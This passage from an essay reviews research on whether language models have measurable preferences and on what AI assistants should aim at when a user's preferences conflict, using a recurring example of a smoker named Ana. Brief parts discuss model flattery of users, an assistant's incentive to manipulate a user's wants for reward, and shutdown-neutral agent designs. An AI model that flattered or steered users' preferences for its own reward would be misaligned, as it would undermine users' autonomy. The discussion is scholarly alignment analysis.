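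Their practical advice avoids most of these problems. They suggest that developers show each rater 5–8% of her items a second time, at least 20 items later, and let her say she is unsure. On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Inconsistent answers to identical items give a developer much better grounds for suspecting a careless rater than inconsistent answers to different requests on the same theme. They acknowledge, though, that these repeats wouldn't show whether an inconsistent rater had no preference or had constructed a new one each time.

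## Measured preferences of language models

Researchers have also begun to ask whether language models have preferences of their own. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one token, or piece of a word, at a time. In some ways it is easier to study than Ana, because an experimenter can ask it the same question thousands of times, swap the options or change one word, and start each time with a blank conversation. A model questioned this way can't remember its earlier answers and stay consistent with them, as the business students who priced a keyboard could.

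Despite these advantages, researchers can't infer a model's goals from its choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any policy, so even a complete record of a model's answers would be compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner.

### Fitting a ranking to paired choices

Most of this research follows the method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked a model about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used only some of them, by default about 9,000.

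To turn the answers into a ranking, they assumed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. To compare $x$ with another outcome $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by a measure of how much the gap varies:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. This is another version of noisy choice, except that some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others.

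The experimenter fits the averages and variances to the answers for some of the pairs, then checks whether they predict the answers for the rest. Mazeika and colleagues correctly predicted 92.0% of the held-out answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% of those from a program that answered at random. The largest models also had cycles in less than 1% of the triples of outcomes sampled. Their answers therefore fit something close to a single ranking, and the fit improved as models became more capable.

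"Preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a mental attitude or a judgement of what is better. This method is closest to the third meaning, because the model gives a judgement and nothing happens as a result. Mazeika and colleagues call these mainly stated preferences, but they conclude that the models have value systems that may guide their behaviour.

Forced choice can also hide gaps in a ranking. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome in half of its answers, and the experimenter would record it as indifferent. A model with no view about parrots and property rights also has to pick a letter. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a missing preference, in models or in human raters.

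From GPT-4o's answers about saving different numbers of people, they calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. They fitted a curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ for each country, where $N$ is the number of lives, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. If a model's answers respond only weakly to numbers, $a$ is small, and even a slight preference between countries turns into a large ratio. The bias may be real, but the ten-to-one ratio could partly reflect insensitivity to numbers.

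Two further results bear on whether the ranking is more than a pattern in answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple program (a probe) to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. With the larger models, it did almost as well as the fitted ranking. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it to make decisions. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the two-option format, but it still comes only from the models' answers.

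### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks. Each model had to name one task and then start work on it, so that its choice had consequences. They use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Three of the tasks were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing metaphors, crossword clues and joke expansions of acronyms). When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among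 the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58, which could be due to chance, among the nine that never do.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Nearly every model's favourites were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. To create these, the researchers first let models write about anything they liked, which mostly produced contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and silence. They then had a model invent questions that would lead to similar essays.

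Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are hard to explain by training, since developers want models that will do tedious work and answer ordinary questions. But they had no access to versions of the models from before the final stages of training, so they couldn't test where the preferences came from. A model may choose to sort fewer words because it is less likely to make a mistake, or because people in its training text would choose the same. And if a model readily writes contemplative essays when nobody asks for anything in particular, the same tendency may lead it to pick the question that calls for one. On the dispositional meaning, these would still be preferences, but they would be weaker evidence of an attitude behind the choices.

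Having to do the task is also a less reliable incentive for a model than for a person. Lichtenstein and Slovic paid gamblers because gamblers are known to want money. We don't know whether sorting 160 words is a burden to a model, so an experimenter can't assume that having to do it makes the model choose more carefully.

### When the order of the options matters

Some models' choices depended heavily on which option came first. Wang and colleagues estimated that with two equally attractive jobs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would favour the first by odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards the second. In some models, the favoured position changed with the type of option. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, tended to pick the second of two questions but the first of two jobs. The bias was generally smaller in models that reason before answering.

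This complicates their finding that more capable models have fewer cycles. They showed each pair once, in a random order, so a model that always took the first option would in effect choose at random, and a quarter of its triples would form cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong order biases, the correlation between capability and cycles hardly changed for questions (from −0.67 to −0.60), though it became less certain. For jobs, it weakened to −0.25, which can't be distinguished from zero with the 13 models left.

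They prefer the results for all 20 models because, they argue, choices that form cycles are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone could exploit the model, as the dean exploited the job candidate. But if the aim is to learn whether capable models have more settled rankings of jobs, we learn very little from a model that just picks the first option.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied the same problem with investments. They asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk, and to reply with a single letter. For seven of the models, they could read the score the model gives each letter before it picks one at random, so they didn't need to sample answers. The odds between the two letters follow the formula for noisy choice,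 where the scores are the values of the options and a setting called temperature controls how random the output is.

Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the scores as directly observable utilities. This is an advantage over studying people, but the formula alone isn't evidence of a model's preferences, because it applies to every word the model writes. A model completing a recipe gives "salt" a higher score than "sand", and nobody would conclude that it prefers salt. Buchanan and Foster accept that the scores might not behave like preferences, so they test whether they do.

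The models did well on several of the tests. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. When a model ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third, it nearly always ranked the first above the third as well, although Claude 4.5 Haiku did so only 86% of the time. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk by a number $\beta$ in the utility function

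$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. All 12 models were averse to risk ($\beta > 0$), with estimates from about 0.003 to 0.011. This range is wide enough to matter. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and a riskier one with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 25. At 0.003 the riskier portfolio is better (7.8 against 4.6), and at 0.011 the safe one is (3.6 against 2.0).

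The models did worse when how the options were presented should have made no difference. When both letters labelled the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between those two, by a factor of about 15 in the worst case. Buchanan and Foster point out that choosing between identical portfolios by their letter costs nobody anything, and that the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences. Both points are fair, but they also mean that a model's choice between two nearly equal investments may depend on which comes first.

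So Buchanan and Foster, like Wang and colleagues, measure dispositions to choose. Their results concern answers given without reasoning, and models that can reason first may be less sensitive to which options are offered.

### Judgements about what a user wants

People increasingly ask language models to choose on their behalf, which requires the models to judge what their users prefer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of what a user cares about and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it and another offer equally attractive to the user.

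A model's answers about the most a user would pay for each option should agree with its answers about what price change would make the options equally good. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $220, and up to $500 for one listed at $360. The first flight leaves the user $180 better off and the second $140, so the second would have to be $40 cheaper to match the first. If the model instead answers that the second could cost $30 more and still match the first, its answers are inconsistent about which flight is better for the user.

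Ford and colleagues repeated each question 15 times and looked for a single set of values that would fit a model's average answers. For every model, they could reject the claim that such a set existed for all nine combinations of user and product. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels. The two ways of asking clearly supported opposite choices in 2–13% of the comparisons, depending on the model. Qwen 3.6 27B failed the test in the fewest combinations but had the largest errors for hotels, so it may have passed the others mainly because its answers varied too much for the test to detect a conflict.

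This is much like what happened when students chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so they can't tell whether the models were less consistent than the users they stood in for. They also didn't measure accuracy, and a model could be perfectly consistent but wrong about the user.

"Preference" here means the user's preferences. A model might have a stable preference ranking of its own and still describe other people's badly, just as Ana's shopkeeper might know exactly what he likes and be confused about what she likes.

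### Whether favoured outcomes motivate better work

If a ranking describes what a model wants, the model should presumably do more to bring about the outcomes at the top. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, so they were looking for preferences in the sense of attitudes that help cause action. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit rankings for seven models. The outcomes were political policies and the saving of various numbers of people or animals. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

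The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece of work was better without seeing the promised outcome.

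The same judges also compared work written under other pairs of prompts:

| Prompt tested | Compared with | How often its work won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome high in the model's ranking | Outcome low in its ranking | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Work done for a favoured outcome was no better than the ordinary work that the plea for effort had improved on, which suggests that the models hadn't already been trying their hardest in both versions of the first test. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote essays improved the results. Even the chance to save 1,000 people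 produced no better work than a competition with no outcome at stake.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives, and that disturbing ones are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The result is strong evidence that a coherent ranking doesn't automatically motivate a model, but weaker evidence that the models don't care about the outcomes. As with Ana and the course for smokers, the same behaviour could come from a weak desire or a lack of belief. A model might write no better for a favoured outcome because the ranking doesn't motivate it, or because it doesn't represent the sponsor as real. The harmful outcomes did make the work worse, so the promises had some effect. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the models may have been reacting only to the words.

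Quality of work may also be the wrong place to look for evidence of a model's preferences. A conscientious translator who cares a great deal about pandas might still translate equally well for every client. Similarly, a model trained to follow instructions might try harder when told to but not when offered something. Its preferences might then affect its behavior only where the instructions leave it a choice. Research by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman describe, gives this some support. The models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

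### What would show that a ranking is a goal

A ranking that predicts held-out choices is more than a list of the answers already given. By contrast, one of the degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof gives an agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does, and if that explanation were based only on the recorded choices, it would predict nothing about new pairs. But many things besides a goal could produce predictable answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training text is responsible. A model that had learned how a certain sort of person would answer could rank outcomes very consistently without pursuing any of them.

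Better evidence would come from checking whether a model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues tested something related with 20 small scenarios, in which one situation was more likely than another to lead to a good result. The larger models ranked the situations roughly as someone would if they valued each situation for its likely results. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, the pattern disappeared. This suggests that the rankings reflect realistic expectations about which situations lead to which results, but the models were still only comparing descriptions.

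A more demanding test would give a model a real task and two methods of completing it, one of which would also produce an outcome high in the model's ranking. The instructions would not mention preferences. The experimenter would then switch which method produced that outcome. If the model still chose whichever method produced it, regardless of how the options were ordered and worded, and even when that took extra work, it would be hard to explain the choice as a habit of answering questions in a certain way. The experimenter would also need evidence that the model treated the outcome as real.

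Researchers can also change a model's preferences more precisely than anyone could change Ana's. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model towards two different attitudes to risk, and its choices between portfolios closely matched both targets. Mazeika and colleagues retrained another model to answer like a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. If such training changed only the answers to similar questions, it would have taught the model a way of answering. If it also changed the methods the model chose in unrelated tasks, that would be good evidence of something more like a goal.

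Until someone runs such tests, an instrumentalist can't say whether these models are rational. Suppose a model ranks saving 1,000 people far above saving one, but writes an ordinary essay when a better one might save the 1,000. If the ranking reflects the model's ends, the model has neglected an obvious means to one of them, but if the ranking only describes how the model answers questions, it has made no mistake.

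## What an artificial agent should aim at when human preferences are ambiguous

Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that does her shopping. On Sunday night she tells it to refuse any order for cigarettes, whatever she says later. On Monday morning she tells it to forget that and order a pack. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes almost the same case, in which a woman called Alice asks her assistant to refuse unhealthy food and later wants help ordering some. An economist who can't rank two options can leave the question open, but the assistant has to either order the pack or not.

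An artificial agent's designers could have it combine Ana's conflicting preferences into one ranking, stay uncertain about what she wants, or leave some of her options unranked. They could also have it follow standards that don't come from her preferences.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Value learning means having an artificial agent learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. Narrow value learning covers one task. For example, a shopping assistant might learn which brands Ana likes and how much extra she will pay for them. Ambitious value learning covers everything a person cares about. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning a utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. A system that imitated Ana would at best run her life as well as she does, but one that maximised the right utility function could do better.

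*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises preference-based methods but accepts them for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they are usually willing to trade one value off against another, so a single scale represents their preferences well enough. But a narrow task can still include a choice on which the person has no settled view, such as whether Ana should buy the cigarettes on her grocery list.

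An ambitious learner also needs a model of human mistakes, or it would learn to repeat them. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggests first finding out how people want their lives to go, then learning their other values from lives that go that way. The post's author replies that this assumes anything a person does may be a mistake, except what she says about how she wants to live. The reader admits to almost certainly being mistaken about how they want to live, too. In Ana's case, trusting such statements would favour Sunday's instruction, but only if her Monday request for a pack doesn't count as one.

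The author also defends a true utility function against the objection that people contradict themselves. If every possible sequence of actions has a place in some ranking, one sequence is best, and some utility function makes it optimal. Another reader answers that anyone producing this ranking would face difficult judgement calls and have no standard for checking them. That objection seems fair in Ana's case, since ranking every life she might lead would already require an answer about smoking.

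### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell its goals from its mistakes. In 2019 Armstrong proposed supplying the missing assumptions explicitly. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes his programme as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI system does most of the work of inferring preferences, and people supply the assumptions and the method for combining the results.

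Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her own mind between two situations that differ in one respect. Ana may think that she would rather climb the stairs without wheezing, or that coffee is dull without a cigarette. The system would look for such comparisons by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb her thinking as little as possible. It would give each one a weight $w_i$ for how strongly she holds it, extend it to situations she hasn't considered, put them all on a common scale and add them up:

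$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x).$$

Her preferences about her own preferences would then raise or lower the weights. Suppose that health favours stopping by 3 units and pleasure favours smoking by 4, but that Ana wishes she didn't want cigarettes. If this wish halves the weight on pleasure, the total favours stopping by $3 - 2 = 1$. If it reduces that weight by only a tenth, the total favours smoking by $3.6 - 3 = 0.6$. The facts about Ana are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on a rule that the designer chose.

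Armstrong openly calls treating certain features of people's mental models as their preferences a normative assumption. He aims for an adequate utility function and doesn't claim that it is the only right one. He hopes that different ways of combining the preferences would all avoid disasters. Avoiding disasters is a sensible standard for a very powerful system, but it doesn't help Ana's assistant, because neither ordering the pack nor refusing is a disaster of the kind he has in mind. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences. This can show that the procedure gives an answer, but there is no independent answer to compare it with.

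Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume instead that people's apparent mistakes mostly come from using limited time and attention sensibly. An observer who assumed this could dismiss the idea that Ana always chooses what she hates most, and would give more weight to decisions she had thought about for longer, which probably favours her decision on Sunday night. This is more natural than most assumptions, but it is still an assumption about which of her choices should count.

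In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation that people choose for a purpose, not a fact about the world. The interpretation feels like a fact because humans instinctively interpret one another in similar ways. A reader objects that he really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies it is wrong. Like Davidson, the reader compares preferences to temperature, since some things really are hotter than others whichever scale people use.

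The reader seems to be right about agony, but the comparison again fails for smoking if Ana has no ranking for the numbers to represent. Armstrong also foresaw that a person might reject the system's account of her preferences just because it came from a machine. He wondered whether a system with a safe enough account should subtly manipulate her into accepting it. Ana would have good reason to object, because the account would depend on the designer's choices as well as on her.

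### Staying uncertain about what someone wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model in which the machine never assumes that it knows the goal. Researchers now often call it an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$ from the start, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot doesn't take over the human's desires. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it wants her to have coffee, and doesn't want any itself.

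Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a human makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, since they are worth slightly more. A robot that had thought all values of $\theta$ equally likely, and assumed she was just making whichever item she valued more, would now estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands she is signalling that she values them about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

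The original model assumes that the human acts rationally. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games that also let them relax this assumption. In their larger games, the human still taught the robot, and the robot learned from it.

Uncertainty is clearly useful if Ana has a definite preference that her assistant doesn't know, because it gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she prefers to stop. Doing what she prefers has a value of 10 to her, doing the opposite has a value of 0, and having to answer a question reduces the value by 1. If the assistant acts on its best guess, the expected value to her is 6. If it asks first and she tells it, the value is 9.

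This calculation assumes that Ana's answer reports a preference she already had. If she forms the preference only when the assistant asks, there was no value of $\theta$ for her to report. If her answer depends on how the question is worded, the assistant chooses her answer by choosing the wording, but records it as something it learned.

More evidence could even make matters worse. Suppose Ana asks for cigarettes half the time and for help with stopping the other half. An assistant that assumed her choices were noisy signs of a fixed ranking would become more and more confident that she was indifferent, even if she had no ranking of the two. It might then choose cigarettes for her because of a small discount.

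A designer could make the assistant uncertain about whether Ana has a ranking at all. That would be an improvement, because the assistant might notice that her answers depended on its questions. But the designer would also have to decide what the assistant should do if it concluded that she had none. The assistance game doesn't specify this, because it defines helping Ana as increasing a reward that she already knows.

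### Leaving options unranked

An assistant could represent Ana's preferences with gaps in them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend methods that give each option several scores, or a range of values, in place of a single number. Suppose the assistant scores three plans for health and pleasure:

| Plan | Health | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on smoking | 2 | 8 |
| Stop without help | 8 | 3 |
| Stop with nicotine patches | 8 | 5 |

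The agent can tell Ana that patches are better than stopping without help, because they are as good for her health and more pleasant. It has no grounds for ranking either plan above or below smoking. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule of ranking options only where a person's choices are unambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues value such gaps in the ranking because an assistant with a complete ranking might keep steering a person towards one outcome before she had formed any preference about it.

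The gap doesn't determine what the assistant should do on Monday, however. Neither ordering the pack nor refusing to order it is neutral, so the designer still has to choose a default.

Whether the assistant should itself have incomplete preferences is a separate question. Money pumps needn't rule them out, because an agent can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen developed this defence into a formal rule in 2023.

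They also give a reason for wanting such gaps. An assistant might get a reward of 10 for carrying out an easy request, such as ordering cigarettes, and 6 for a hard one, such as helping Ana through withdrawal. If it tries to maximize its total reward over time, it has an incentive to talk her out of quitting, because easy requests bring more reward. Telling it to do whatever she currently asks doesn't remove this incentive, because it can influence what she asks.

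Their remedy adapts an idea that Elliott Thornley proposed for agents that should neither seek nor resist being shut down. The assistant would rank all outcomes that follow the same series of requests, but would have no preference between outcomes that follow different series. It would then try to carry out whichever request Ana made, without consistently preferring one request to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to build this on a large scale, and that Thornley's training method may not work when requests change. The proposal also doesn't settle whether Ana's current request is Monday's order or Sunday's instruction to ignore it.

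### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main proposal is that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role, much as people expect certain conduct from a doctor or a teacher, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are a poor foundation for deciding how a machine should act. They think developers already do something like this, since people who rate a language model's responses usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it.

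Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose AI should aim to be a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the decision to her. It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating her. It also takes other people into account, and might refuse to help her harm them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer these standards as suggestions and think society should settle them collectively.

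These norms conflict over Ana's cigarettes. Leaving hard decisions to her favors ordering the pack, while putting her values ahead of her immediate requests favors refusing. Familiar roles don't settle the matter either, because an AI assistant can be asked to act as both a shop assistant and a coach in the same conversation. A shop assistant who refused to serve her would be overstepping, but a coach she had hired to help her stop smoking might be failing her by going out to buy the pack.

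Norms are clearer about how the assistant should behave while it helps Ana. Whatever she prefers, it shouldn't tell her that her brand is harmless, pretend that the shop is closed, or word a question to steer her towards a particular answer. The assistant can follow these rules without knowing whether she would rather stop.

People can also agree on a norm when there is no preference to discover. For example, they might decide that when a user cancels an instruction meant to protect her from temptation, the assistant should remind her of it, wait an hour and then do as she asks. That rule wouldn't show which of Ana's instructions expressed her real preference, but she would know how the assistant would respond.

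A defender of preference-based methods could reply that this only moves the ambiguity from preferences to norms. Somebody has to ask people which norms they accept, and their answers may depend on the wording, just as their other preferences do. Many people want AI systems to be truthful but mean different things by it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. If most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, counting all raters' judgements equally will build it into the system. They suggest giving the people most affected more weight, or sometimes a veto, but people can dispute which of these is fair.

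The defender can add that the alternatives still rely on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a good assistant has to learn what each user wants, although they treat this as separate from learning how to help. A utility function can also depend on what happened earlier, so it could include Ana's wish to keep promises to herself. These are good replies, but a function that depends on the past is even harder to infer from behaviour, because many more functions fit what she does.

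Researchers often don't say what their systems should aim at. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 widely cited papers, published from 2016 to 2024, on aligning AI systems with human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute, though newer work may be more careful. The review supports the complaint that the field has taken preferences for granted, but it doesn't show that norms would work better.

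### When the assistant changes what people want

All these proposals become harder to apply if the assistant can change Ana's preferences. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on a person's state of mind, $\theta$, and the AI system's actions can alter that state. A designer then has to choose which version of the person should judge what the system does.

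In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Each exposure is worth −100 to him now, but +100 once he believes the theories. If the system adds up his rewards as he experiences them, three exposures come to $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Judging every exposure by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he already believed the theories at the start, the system would keep him that way.

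Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same rewards can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the system is urging Ana not to smoke. She hates the urging at first, but is glad of it once she has stopped. Many people would approve of the influence on Ana and object to the influence on Bob, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each. Applied to Ana, they might lead to results like these:

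| What the assistant tries to maximise | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Her satisfaction at each moment, by her preferences at the time | Make her easier to satisfy |
| Her satisfaction, as she judges it at the end | Soothe her worries until she is content to smoke |
| Her satisfaction by her initial preferences | Hold her to Sunday's resolution even if she sincerely reconsiders |
| Her satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without it | Treat what the addiction makes her want as the standard |
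| Her satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her preferences develop | Avoid helping her to stop, in case she loses the desire to smoke |
| Her satisfaction at the next moment only | Order the pack |
| Her satisfaction by the preferences its designer considers correct | Follow the designer's view of smoking |
| Only improvements that every version of her would accept | Very often, nothing |

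The standard in the second row resembles the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because people rate a response after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models flatter their users. The short-sighted standard isn't safe either, because a system that considers only the next moment may show people misleading headlines to get clicks, even if people later lose trust in it.

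The last standard is the most cautious. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected reward of the assistant's policy $\pi$, as judged by the version of Ana with state of mind $\theta$. The policy is acceptable only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ she could come to have},$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Telling Ana about a patch that makes withdrawal easier might pass this test. Ordering cigarettes would fail if some future Ana would wish it hadn't. But that favours Sunday's instruction only because refusing an order counts as doing nothing. If the shop sent her a pack automatically every week, doing nothing would keep her supplied, and cancelling the delivery would need everyone's consent.

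Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows every reward function a person might have, so better data about Ana would not remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably well without a theory of whose preferences count.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will influence what people want in any case, so designers should set limits on how they do it. A system would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

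- It doesn't create too much conflict between her urges, goals, commitments and values.
- She doesn't come to regret what happened, judging by her preferences at the end.
- It doesn't change her preferences too much or too fast.
- It doesn't make her beliefs about the relevant facts less accurate.
- It keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

For the limit on influence, they compare her expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline, such as little or no intervention. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the two at time $t$, the policy must satisfy

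$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t < \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t,$$

where $B$ limits the total change and $\delta_{\max}$ the change at any one time.

The condition about beliefs would clearly help Ana, since it forbids the assistant to reassure her with falsehoods. The other conditions are less decisive. The assistant could reduce her inner conflict by strengthening her resolve to quit or by persuading her not to worry about smoking. She might endorse either result afterwards, partly because the assistant had shaped the preferences she was judging by. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, but if the baseline is that she keeps smoking, it also limits how far the assistant can help her want to quit. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough in cases of addiction.

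They leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits for others to choose, and they haven't tested the framework on people. They describe it as a starting point and accept that others could defend different conditions. But the framework makes designers state how much influence they are willing to allow, which the usual methods leave implicit.

Kanwal and Tran also propose that the requirements grow with a system's influence. An app that fills Ana's orders and keeps no record of them could reasonably sell her the pack, as the shopkeeper does. An assistant that talks to her every day would need stricter limits, because after a year she might want to smoke, or to stop, partly because of what it had said to her.
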